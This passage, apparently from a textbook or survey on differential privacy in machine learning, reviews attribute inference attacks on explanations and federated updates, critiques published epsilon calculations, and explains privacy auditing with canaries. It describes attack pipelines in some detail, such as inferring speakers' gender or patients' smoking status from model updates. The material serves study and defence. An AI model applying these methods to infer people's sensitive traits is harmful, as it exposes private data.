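### Explanations of individual predictions

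Many services explain their predictions by scoring how much each input contributed. Vasisht Duddu and Antoine Boutet inferred race and sex from such explanations on four datasets and four kinds of model. Their attack did better with the explanations alone than with the predictions alone. It worked even when the developers had removed race and sex from the data, because other traits can correlate with them. *SoK* (2026), a survey of privacy attacks that use explanations, recommends comparing such attacks with guesses based on how common each value is and with guesses based on the correlated traits.

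Private training would not prevent attribute inference from model explanations. It protects the records used to train the model, but an explanation concerns the record that someone submits for a prediction. A hospital that publishes explanations for its current patients therefore needs to protect those patients' records separately.

### Inferring gender from speech updates

Other attackers work from a single client's update. Feng, Hashemi and colleagues (2021), in *Attribute Inference Attack of Speech Emotion Recognition on Federated Learning*, attacked a system that learns to recognise emotions in speech. The attacker wants to know a speaker's gender and proceeds in four steps:

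1. Collect public recordings of emotional speech from speakers whose gender is known.
2. Simulate federated training on these recordings, with the same network and settings as the real system, and save every simulated client's update.
3. Train a classifier to predict a simulated client's gender from its update.
4. Apply the classifier to the real client's update.

The attacker first divides each update by the learning rate and the number of local steps, so that it resembles an average gradient. Most of the information came from the network's first layer. This fits the earlier heart patient example, where the first layer's gradient was the patient's data multiplied by the prediction error.

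Feng, Peri and Narayanan (2022), in *User-Level Differential Privacy against Attribute Inference Attack of Speech Emotion Recognition*, tested the same attack on noisy updates. They used three collections of acted speech. When one collection served as the private data, the attacker trained on the other two. Before training, the researchers rescaled each speaker's features to the same average, which removes simple clues such as a higher average pitch.

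The six tests use two sets of speech features on each of three collections. The table shows the attacker's average recall when the attacker sees one update. This is the mean of the share of men and the share of women identified correctly, so guessing gives 50%. The last column shows the system's average recall in recognizing emotions, averaged over the six tests.

| Nominal $\varepsilon$ | Gender, lowest and highest test | Emotion |
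|---|---|---|
| no noise | 78–93% | 59.3% |
| 50 | 52–69% | 58.5% |
| 25 | 51–59% | 57.6% |
| 10 | 50–52% | 57.1% |
| 5 | 49–50% | 53.8% |

Noise with a nominal $\varepsilon$ of 50 removed most of the attacker's success with little loss of performance on the emotion task. But the server chose 10% of the clients in each of 200 rounds, so each client sent about 20 updates. When the attacker combined all of a client's updates, its average recall at $\varepsilon = 50$ rose as high as 82.3%. At $\varepsilon = 10$ and $\varepsilon = 5$, using more updates made little difference.

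### What the speech system's epsilon means

Feng, Peri and Narayanan describe their guarantee as user-level, but the noise does not provide one. They set its standard deviation to

$$\sigma = \frac{2\eta C}{|D|}\cdot\frac{\sqrt{2qT\ln(1/\delta)}}{\varepsilon} ,$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $C$ the clipping length, $|D|$ the client's number of recordings, $q$ the share of clients in each round and $T$ the number of rounds.

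They chose a $\delta$ of 0.5. A procedure that publishes all of a client's recordings half the time would satisfy that guarantee for every $\varepsilon$. With a $\delta$ of $10^{-5}$, the same formula would require four times as much noise.

Dividing by $|D|$ is a more basic problem. Replacing all of a client's recordings can move its clipped update by as much as $2\eta C$, but the formula divides this by the number of recordings, as if only one of them could change. For a client with 40 recordings, the noise is 40 times too small to hide the client. It may be too small even to hide one recording, because the system clips the client's whole gradient rather than each recording's gradient.

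The formula also omits the part of the privacy loss that grows with the square of $\mu$. For a nominal $\varepsilon$ of 50, it sets the noise at about a tenth of the assumed sensitivity. Over 20 updates, the average privacy loss is then about 900, even if the assumed sensitivity is correct. The same omission makes the classical rule for a single release fail at large $\varepsilon$.

In two of the three collections, Feng and colleagues also divided each speaker's recordings among ten clients to get enough clients for the simulation, so even a correct client-level guarantee would have covered only a tenth of each speaker's data. The recall figures still show how the attack responds to the amount of noise, but the $\varepsilon$ values next to them are almost useless for judging a speaker's privacy.

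Tan, Li and colleagues (2024) used the same formula in *Investigating Effective Speaker Property Privacy Protection in Federated Learning* and extended the attack to age and race. Without protection, the attack succeeded 78% to 87% of the time across the three traits. They compared adding noise to the updates with adding noise to the trait itself. In their method, a program extracts a numerical summary of a trait, such as the speaker's age, from a recording and replaces it with one drawn at random from a public collection, where similar summaries are more likely to be drawn. The program then synthesises new speech with the substituted trait, and the client trains on that speech.

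This gave a better balance between protection and emotion recognition than adding noise to the updates. However, it protected only the trait it was designed for, so disguising age or race did little against the attack on gender.

Tan and colleagues claim that replacing one summary with another changes the probability of any output by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon d}$, where $d$ is the distance between the summaries. Their proof treats the selection weights as probabilities without dividing them by their sum, which also depends on the original summary. Correcting for this doubles the exponent to $2\varepsilon d$. The guarantee also covers only the summary, and any trace of the trait in the rest of the recording passes into the new speech.

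### Attackers who expect the defence

Feng, Peri and Narayanan tested an attack classifier trained on updates without noise. A real attacker may know that the clients add noise, since system designers often publish such details, and can train on updates with the same noise. Tests with an attacker that doesn't adapt to the defence can therefore make the defence look better than it is.

In a 2024 study of gradients, Li and colleagues tested five defences against both fixed and adaptive attackers. In the main experiment, a client computes a gradient on 16 census records, all of men or all of women, to train a model that predicts income. The records omit sex, which the attacker has to infer from the gradient. The attacker builds single-sex batches from 1,000 similar records, computes their gradients and trains a classifier on those gradients. An adaptive attacker also applies the client's defence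 to the gradients before training the classifier.

The measure of success was the AUROC, the probability that the attacker gives a random batch of women a higher score for "female" than a random batch of men. Random guessing gives 0.5. Without a defence, an attacker who watched many rounds reached 0.99. This attacker trains a new classifier for every round and sums the classifiers' log probabilities to combine weak evidence across rounds.

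Three of the defences change the gradient without a formal guarantee. One deletes the 99% of entries with the smallest values, another keeps only the sign of each entry, and a third makes small changes designed to mislead the defender's own classifier. Advantage is the attacker's improvement over always guessing the more common sex, as a share of the largest possible improvement. It was 0.94 without a defence. All three defences reduced it to zero for the fixed attacker, but with 99% of the entries deleted, it was 0.78 for the adaptive attacker.

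The misleading changes to the gradients made the adaptive attacker's guesses perfect. The defender computes these changes from the true sex of the people in the batch, so their pattern differs between men and women. The changes mislead a fixed attacker, but an attacker who trains on altered gradients learns to recognise the pattern.

DP-SGD was the only defence that reduced the adaptive attacker's advantage to almost zero, but this result depended on how the attacker compressed the gradients. The attacker has to compress them because a gradient has far too many entries for a classifier trained on 1,000 records. Max-pooling keeps the largest of every three neighbouring entries. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the 50 directions in which the attacker's own gradients vary most and keeps only the gradient's position along them.

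| Noise on each entry | Compression | Nominal $\varepsilon$ per step | Exact $\varepsilon$ per step | AUROC | Correct guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | max-pooling | 97 | 284 | 0.30 | 57% |
| 0.1 | PCA | 97 | 284 | 0.98 | 94% |
| 1.5 | PCA | 6.5 | 6.1 | 0.70 | 70% |

Both attackers in the table knew about the noise. PCA worked much better than max-pooling because the noise is equally strong in every direction, while the difference between men and women lies mostly along a few directions. Keeping 50 directions discards nearly all the noise and little of the difference. Max-pooling mixes the noise with the difference, since the largest of three noisy entries is often the one with the most noise.

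All values of $\varepsilon$ are for $\delta = 10^{-5}$. The nominal values come from the classical rule, which fails when the noise is only a twentieth of the clipping length, as in the first two rows. The failure of max-pooling at this noise level is better explained by the weakness of max-pooling than by the noise. Even that attack may have picked up some information, because its AUROC of 0.30 is well below chance, and reversing its ranking would have given 0.70.

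Fifteen times as much noise greatly weakened the PCA attack. Always guessing "man" is right about 68% of the time in this data, so 70% accuracy is a small gain. The AUROC of 0.70 is less reassuring, because the attacker can still rank batches much better than chance. Noise strong enough to stop the attacks fully often left the income model with poor accuracy. Even when an attack fails, a better one may later succeed.

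### Why a shared trait escapes record-level noise

Li and colleagues found that when all the records in a batch share a trait, larger batches make the trait easier to infer. Every attack in their study improved as the batch grew, because averaging over more records cancels out the differences between them and leaves the shared trait.

Suppose a client adds up the gradients of all its recordings, after clipping each one to length 1, and adds noise with a standard deviation of 4. Replacing one recording can move the sum by at most 2, which gives a $\mu$ of 0.5, a reasonably private value for a single release. Now suppose that each recording of a woman moves the sum by 0.1 in some direction, and each recording of a man moves it by 0.1 the other way. An attacker who knows the direction and can subtract everything else guesses the speaker's gender from the sign of the remainder:

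| Recordings | Movement due to gender | Attacker's accuracy, noise of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 51% |
| 16 | 1.6 | 66% |
| 100 | 10 | 99.4% |

The record-level guarantee is correct in every row. It hides any single recording, but all of a speaker's recordings reflect their gender, so only the much weaker guarantee for a group of records applies to gender.

With client-level noise, the client clips its whole update to length 1, so gender can move the update by at most 1 in either direction, however many recordings the client holds. With the same noise of 4, the attacker's accuracy cannot exceed 60%. If the client sends 20 updates with this noise and gender moves each one the same way, the limit rises to 87%, which is why the attack on speech improved when more updates leaked. Keeping the limit at 60% over all 20 updates takes noise of about 18.

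Removing clients' names does not stop an attacker from linking their updates across rounds. *IntraShuffler* (2026) studies clients who add noise according to their own privacy budgets and send their updates through a shuffler. A client whose data differs from the others' tends to push the model in a similar direction every round, and an attacker can use that direction to link the client's updates and infer broad features of its data. The server also sees which privacy level each update belongs to, so the attacker can adjust the noise removal to each level. A valid client-level guarantee for the whole run would cover this attack, since it limits what anyone can learn even from correctly linked updates.

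### Inferring smoking from medical charges

An attacker can also use a client's update as a model to guess a sensitive trait in each of the client's records. In *Attribute Inference Attacks for Federated Regression Tasks* (Diana, Marfoq and colleagues, 2024), the attacker already knows the rest of each record, including the true value of the outcome that the model predicts. For example, the attacker knows a patient's age, weight and medical charges, but not whether the patient smokes. The attacker uses the model to predict the patient's charges as a smoker and as a non-smoker, then picks the smoking status whose prediction is closer to the actual charges.

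For linear models, they prove that this attack is right for at least a share

$$1 - \frac{4E}{\theta_s^2}$$

of the client's records, where $E$ is the model's mean squared error on those records and $\theta_s$ is the effect of the trait on the prediction. The reason is that the attacker guesses wrongly only if the model's error on a record is at least half of $\theta_s$, and a small total error leaves room for few such records. Suppose smoking adds $24,000 to the predicted charges. If the typical error is $6,000, the attacker is right for at least 75% of the patients. If it is $3,000, the figure is at least 94%.

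The attack therefore works best on a model that fits the client's own data closely. An attacker who only observes uses the last model the client sent. A dishonest server can do better by returning the client's own model, slightly adjusted, instead of the average of all the clients' models, so that the client keeps training on its own records alone.

Diana and colleagues tried both versions on small neural networks. The medical data has 1,339 patients divided between two clients. In the other two datasets, the attacker infers gender from income and other census traits. One has ten clients in Louisiana, and the other has 51 clients across the whole country. The table shows the share of correct guesses without noise and with record-level noise at $\varepsilon = 1$.

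| Attacker | Noise | Smoking | Gender, Louisiana | Gender, whole country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observes only | none | 95.9% | 75.3% | 55.8% |
| Observes only | $\varepsilon = 1$ | 94.2% | 48.7% | 58.1% |
| Manipulates 50 rounds | none | 96.8% | 94.3% | 78.1% |
| Manipulates 50 rounds | $\varepsilon = 1$ | 94.3% | 71.4% | 57.3% |

The rows without noise average over all the clients, while those with noise cover one client chosen at random, so differences of a few points mean little. The study compares its attack with other attacks but not with imputation. This omission matters most for smoking, because about a fifth of the people in this dataset smoke, so always guessing "non-smoker" would be right about 80% of the time. An attacker who also knows that smokers have much higher medical bills could do better than that without any model.

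The Louisiana result shows that record-level noise can fail to hide a pattern across a client's whole dataset. The researchers arranged the data so that most high earners were men and most low earners were women at five of the clients, and reversed the pattern at the other five. About 90% of each client's records followed its pattern, which is visible only when the records are taken together. An attacker who knew people's incomes and learned only which pattern a client had could therefore guess gender correctly about 90% of the time. With noise, the dishonest server still reached 71% accuracy. A rival attack that uses the gradients reached 78%, but only when told which rounds would give the best result.

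Client-level noise could hide which pattern a Louisiana client has, because its updates would look much the same if it had the opposite pattern. The final model would not reveal the pattern either, since the two groups of clients cancel out in the average. In the national data, most of the gain from manipulating the training disappeared at $\varepsilon = 1$. The attack reached 57%, close to the 58.5% that an attacker would get from the best model trained with the same noise on the client's data alone.

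The link between smoking and medical charges is different because it holds at both clients and among people outside the data. It is also strong enough that the model learned it from about 600 training records per client despite the noise, whereas the weaker link between genes and warfarin doses disappeared at the same $\varepsilon$ with 2,644 patients. Client-level noise with two clients would probably hide the smoking link in this experiment, but only by making the model useless. With thousands of clients, the model would still learn the link, and an insurer could use the model to infer from patients' bills whether they smoke.

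## Measuring privacy loss by attack

The attribute inference experiments measured how often an attack worked at a stated $\varepsilon$. An audit instead calculates the smallest $\varepsilon$ consistent with an attack's error rates. A privacy accountant gives an upper limit on the privacy loss and an audit gives a lower limit, so the true value lies between the two.

The auditor picks a record, called a canary, and trains many models with it and many without it. An attack then guesses, for each model, whether the canary was in the training data, usually from how well the model fits it. By the definition of differential privacy, the attack's detection rate is at most $e^{\varepsilon}$ times its false positive rate, plus $\delta$. Solving for $\varepsilon$, and repeating the argument with the two datasets swapped, gives

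$$\varepsilon \ge \max\left(\ln\frac{1-\delta-\text{FPR}}{\text{FNR}},\; \ln\frac{1-\delta-\text{FNR}}{\text{FPR}}\right) ,$$

where FPR is the false positive rate and FNR the false negative rate.

### Why the number of models matters

In *Adversary Instantiation*, Nasr, Song and colleagues (2021) audited a classifier of CIFAR-10 photographs trained with an $\varepsilon$ of 4 at $\delta = 10^{-5}$. The canary was an ordinary photograph. The attack flagged 1.7% of the models trained with it and 0.2% of those trained without it. For these rates, the formula gives $\ln(0.01699/0.002)$, or 2.14.

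That figure is unreliable because 0.2% of 1,000 models is only two. With 1,000 models of each kind, the 95% Clopper–Pearson confidence intervals extend up to 0.72% for the false positive rate and down to 0.99% for the detection rate. With these values the formula gives about 0.3, and Nasr and colleagues report 0.31.

The number of models also limits the $\varepsilon$ an audit can show, even with a perfect attack. If the attack makes no mistakes on 1,000 models of each kind, its true error rate could still be as high as 0.37%, so the audit can show an $\varepsilon$ of at most 5.60. This limit rises to 7.9 with 10,000 models of each kind and to 10.2 with 100,000. An auditor who trains 1,000 models of each kind therefore cannot confirm a formal $\varepsilon$ of 10.

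### Giving the attacker more power

Nasr and colleagues then strengthened the attacker in stages. The table shows four of their audits. The two middle rows are for a model trained on shopping records.

| What the attacker inserts | What the attacker sees | Formal $\varepsilon$ | Measured $\varepsilon$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary photograph | The final model's answers | 4 | 0.31 |
| One crafted record | Every intermediate model | 2 | 0.25 |
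| A new crafted record at each step | Every intermediate model | 2 | 0.37 |
| A crafted gradient, in a dataset built for the attack | Every intermediate model | 4 | 3.6 |

In the last audit, the other records carry the labels that the untrained model already predicts, so their gradients are almost zero and don't mask the target record's gradient. The attacker also sets the learning rate to zero to keep those gradients small. The test is fair because the guarantee holds for every dataset and learning rate, including those nobody would use to train a useful model. The result of 3.6 means that better accounting can hardly lower the formal figure for DP-SGD without new assumptions about the attacker.

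*Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* (Nasr, Hayes and colleagues, 2023) came close to the formal value on ordinary datasets too. Its canary is a gradient with a single non-zero entry, equal to the clipping length. At each step the attacker measures the noisy gradient sum at that entry. After rescaling, the result is normally distributed, with mean 0 without the canary and mean 1 with it. Every training step gives one such measurement, so the audit needs two training runs instead of thousands. This attacker is realistic in federated learning, where a client sees the shared model and can send any update.

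They also use the trade-off function for Gaussian noise in place of the general formula. Suppose the true $\mu$ is 1, which means an $\varepsilon$ of 4.4 at $\delta = 10^{-5}$. An attacker who puts the cutoff midway between the two distributions makes 31% errors of each kind, and with 1,000 observations of each kind the upper confidence limit is about 33.9%. The general formula gives $\ln(0.661/0.339)$, or 0.67. The Gaussian formula,

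$$\mu \ge \Phi^{-1}(1-\text{FPR}) - \Phi^{-1}(\text{FNR}) ,$$

gives a $\mu$ of 0.83 and so an $\varepsilon$ of 3.5. In their own comparison, the general formula needed 100 million observations to match the formal value, and the Gaussian one needed 1,000.

The saving depends on the noise being Gaussian, because the auditor infers the probability of rare outputs from common ones. A faulty program that published the whole dataset once in 10,000 runs would violate a $\delta$ of $10^{-5}$, and this audit would almost certainly miss it.

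### Auditing with one training run

Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski (2023), in *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run*, use many canaries in a single training run. The auditor flips a coin for each canary to decide whether to include it, trains the model, and scores every canary. The auditor guesses that the highest-scoring canaries were included and the lowest-scoring ones were not, and can skip the rest. When $\delta$ is negligible, the number of correct guesses is stochastically no larger than if each guess were independently right with probability $e^{\varepsilon}/(e^{\varepsilon}+1)$. If an auditor gets 900 of 1,000 guesses right, that probability is at least 88.3% with 95% confidence, so $\varepsilon$ is at least 2.0.

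On CIFAR-10, with a formal $\varepsilon$ of 4, an audit with access to every training step gave a measured value of at least 1.8. The canaries lowered the model's accuracy by less than 5%. Part of the gap between 1.8 and 4 arises because Gaussian noise, unlike randomised response, does not reach the limit on correct guesses.

Another part may be unavoidable. *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?* (2025) notes that audits with many runs approach the true value if the auditor chooses the datasets well, but one-run audits of some algorithms seem not to. For example, a single run of the faulty program that occasionally publishes everything would almost always look harmless.

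*Let's Ask Gauss* (2026) applies a Gaussian approximation to the one-run audit and reaches 63% to 84% of the formal $\varepsilon$ for DP-SGD. It also covers training with correlated noise.

In federated training, the auditor doesn't need separate runs without a canary. Steinke and colleagues credit Galen Andrew, Peter Kairouz and others with observing that the auditor can draw new canaries to represent those left out of training, without training again. Suppose the canaries are invented clients whose updates point in random directions. In a model with a million parameters, the cosine between an unused random direction and the model's total change is close to normal, with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.001. If the canaries that took part have an average cosine of 0.001 and the same standard deviation, $\mu$ is about 1 and the estimated $\varepsilon$ is 4.4. The server can calculate this estimate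 during an ordinary training run and compare it with the accountant's figure.

All these methods require the auditor to choose at random which records go into the training set. *Privacy Auditing with Zero (0) Training Run* (2026) removes that requirement, which would help an outsider who receives a finished model.

### Stronger canaries and a filter against them

When auditors see only the final model, their results depend heavily on the choice of canary. In *Optimizing Canaries for Privacy Auditing with Metagradient Descent*, Boglioni, Liu and colleagues (2025) adjust the canaries by computing how each change to them would affect the final model. Canaries optimised on a small model trained without noise still worked on larger models trained with DP-SGD.

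Pradhan and colleagues, whose audits replace one record with another, tested attackers who could only change a training record and look at the final model. When only the last layer of a pretrained image model was fine-tuned, the measured $\varepsilon$ could exceed the $\varepsilon$ for adding or removing a record. When a network was trained from scratch, the measured $\varepsilon$ for these attackers stayed below that figure, and only attacks using crafted gradients exceeded it. Fine-tuning on a small private dataset is common, so the lower measurements for training from scratch offer little reassurance.

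Modi, Balaji and colleagues (2026) try to reduce the measured $\varepsilon$ in *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD*. In every epoch, their program drops the five records in each class whose gradients have the largest single entry. The choice depends only on each record and the privately trained model, and they prove that the formal $\varepsilon$ does not change. Each audit in the table used 400 models at a formal $\varepsilon$ of 10.

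| Canary | Data | Measured $\varepsilon$, ordinary DP-SGD | Measured $\varepsilon$, with filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image altered to fool the model | Photographs | 1.14 | 0.07 |
| Image altered to fool the model | Digits | 3.03 | 0 |
| Image with a wrong label | Photographs | 0.47 | 0 |
| Image with a wrong label | Digits | 2.45 | 0.69 |
| Image built along the direction in which the data varies least | Photographs | 2.93 | 0 |
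| Image built along the direction in which the data varies least | Digits | 3.46 | 0 |

The filter lowered test accuracy by less than one point. It protects the records it drops, because they stop contributing to the model. But it drops records that look unusual, and auditors choose unusual records as canaries, so the fall to zero is little evidence about the privacy of people whose records look ordinary. In a hospital, the unusual records may belong to patients with rare conditions, and the model would learn less about them. Modi and colleagues found this effect mild when minority groups were large enough or when the filter dropped few records.

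### Auditing a single attribute

Li and colleagues audited how well noise hides one attribute of a record, such as marital status, from an attacker who knows the rest. The auditor chooses a record and flips a coin to decide whether to change the attribute. The attacker sees the noisy gradient of that one record and measures its distance from the gradient expected for the original value. A large distance suggests that the attribute was changed. The researchers designed the record so that the gradients for the original and changed values would differ as much as possible.

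Li and colleagues tested census records with 14 attributes and compared the $\varepsilon$ measured by attribute inference with the formal $\varepsilon$ for a whole record. If the privacy loss were divided equally among the attributes, the formal value would be 14 times the measured one. The formal value was actually about 16 times the measured one with a clipping length of 1.5, and about 26 times with a clipping length of 4. They take this as a reason to tolerate large values of $\varepsilon$ when defending against attribute inference.

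The evidence for that is weak. At their default setting, the formal $\varepsilon$ of a single step was 97. The measured value was lower, between 5 and 6, but that still allows an attacker to be right more than 99% of the time. The figure of 97 comes from the classical rule, and the exact value is 284.

The test may account for much of the gap. The distance adds up the noise across more than a thousand parameters, but an attacker who knows the other 13 attributes can compute the gradient for each possible value of the missing one and discard nearly all of that noise, as the PCA attack in the same study does. The estimate also cannot go much above 8.5 with 5,000 trials, and the widest ratio corresponds to a measured value of 7.4.

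### Why measured and formal values differ

Loose accounting explains some gaps. Basic composition gave an $\varepsilon$ of 17.2 for the earlier run of 125 rounds, but the exact value was 1.00, so no attack could have come near 17.2. Modern accountants have almost eliminated this cause for standard DP-SGD.

Most people's records are also easier to hide than the worst case. The privacy accountant assumes a record whose gradient reaches the full clipping length at every step, in a direction that no other record shares. A photograph that the model already classifies well has a short gradient, and variation among the other photographs' gradients hides part of it. Nasr and colleagues found in 2021 that an attack on an ordinary image of a handwritten digit did no better than chance, and they suggest that the images are too alike for any one of them to matter.

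The accountant also assumes that the attacker sees the model after every step. An attacker with only the final model usually measures less privacy loss, because later training obscures the effects of earlier steps. But Modi and colleagues cite audits that came close to the formal value using only the final model.

Random sampling weakens attacks when the canary rarely takes part. *Canaries in the Bank* (2026), an audit of a method for generating private synthetic data, models a canary user who is eligible but joins only with probability $q$. An auditor who ignored this sampling would look for a trace that is often absent. Pradhan and colleagues found that at low sampling rates the measured $\varepsilon$ was still rising after 2,500 models, so a smaller audit would have understated the leak. *Sequentially Auditing Differential Privacy* (2025), which updates its estimate as observations come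 in, reports that the estimate grows slowly when the formal $\varepsilon$ is 2.75.

### Is a large epsilon good enough?

In *Evaluating Differentially Private Machine Learning in Practice*, Jayaraman and Evans (2019) described a "huge gap" between the guaranteed limits on leakage and the leakage that attacks could measure. They called the guarantees essentially meaningless at settings that kept their models accurate, though the attacks still found little leakage. Other researchers trained language models with an $\varepsilon$ of 100,000, arguing that the measured exposure was negligible.

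The failure of one attack does not show that the next will fail. HAMP, a defence without a formal guarantee, hides how confident a model is in its answers, which defeats attacks that rely on confidence. A later attack used only whether the predicted label stayed correct when the image was flipped or shifted by a few pixels. Modi and colleagues reproduced this attack and detected 28.5% of the mislabelled canaries in the training data while wrongly flagging 0.1% of the others. They accept the same uncertainty about their own filter. Either it gives more privacy than the theory can prove, or auditors need better tests.

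A better argument for large $\varepsilon$ rests on proof. Kulynych and colleagues cite experiments in which an $\varepsilon$ above 10 still prevented practical reconstruction, and their limit on attack success explains why. A Gaussian release with a $\mu$ of 2 has an $\varepsilon$ of 10.0 at $\delta = 10^{-5}$. An attacker who must pick the right record from a million equally likely ones succeeds with probability at most $\Phi(-4.75+2)$, or 0.3%. But for a yes/no trait with even odds, the limit under an add/remove guarantee is 97.7%.

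A hospital worried only about attackers reconstructing whole images can therefore justify an $\varepsilon$ of 10 without relying on failed attacks as evidence. But the same $\varepsilon$ gives almost no assurance that a patient's HIV status will stay private. The margin is even smaller in federated training, because the server or another client may have much of the access that let the strongest attackers reach 3.6 out of 4.

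### What an audit can prove

An audit can show that a claimed $\varepsilon$ is false. *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD* (2026) treats an attack's lower bound above the claimed value as evidence of a violation, subject to the confidence level. The cause may be a mistake in the proof or in the code. Programmers often make subtle errors in clipping or noise that are not visible in the trained model.

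For example, a program might clip at length $C$ but set the noise for $C/2$, one of the errors that *Let's Ask Gauss* tests. If the engineer planned for a $\mu$ of 1 and an $\varepsilon$ of 4.4, the real values are 2 and 10.0. With 1,000 observations of each kind, the general formula typically gives an $\varepsilon$ of only about 3.3, even at a well-chosen cutoff, so the program passes. The Gaussian formula gives about 8.8, which is above the planned 4.4 and so reveals the error. Nasr and colleagues recommend including such audits in the routine tests of private training code. *Privacy Audit as Bits Transmission* (2025) reports catching a faulty implementation with a single run.

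Passing an audit is weaker evidence, because it shows only that the tested attack found no violation with the tested canaries. Auditors can also overstate the privacy loss, for example by choosing the cutoff on the same models that they use to compute the error rates. Nasr and colleagues admit that this common shortcut is technically invalid, and Modi and colleagues warn that such shortcuts can inflate the result. A small excess over the claimed $\varepsilon$ is therefore worth a second audit on fresh models before anyone blames the code.

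In 2025, the US standards agency NIST published guidelines for evaluating claims of differential privacy (Special Publication 800-226). They arrange the things to check in a pyramid, where each level depends on those below it. The $\varepsilon$ and the privacy unit are at the top, the correctness of the algorithms and code is in the middle, and the trust model, security and data collection are at the base. An audit mainly tests the middle level. It would not reveal that a patient's twelve records count as twelve privacy units, or that a server keeps the exact updates it received before adding noise.
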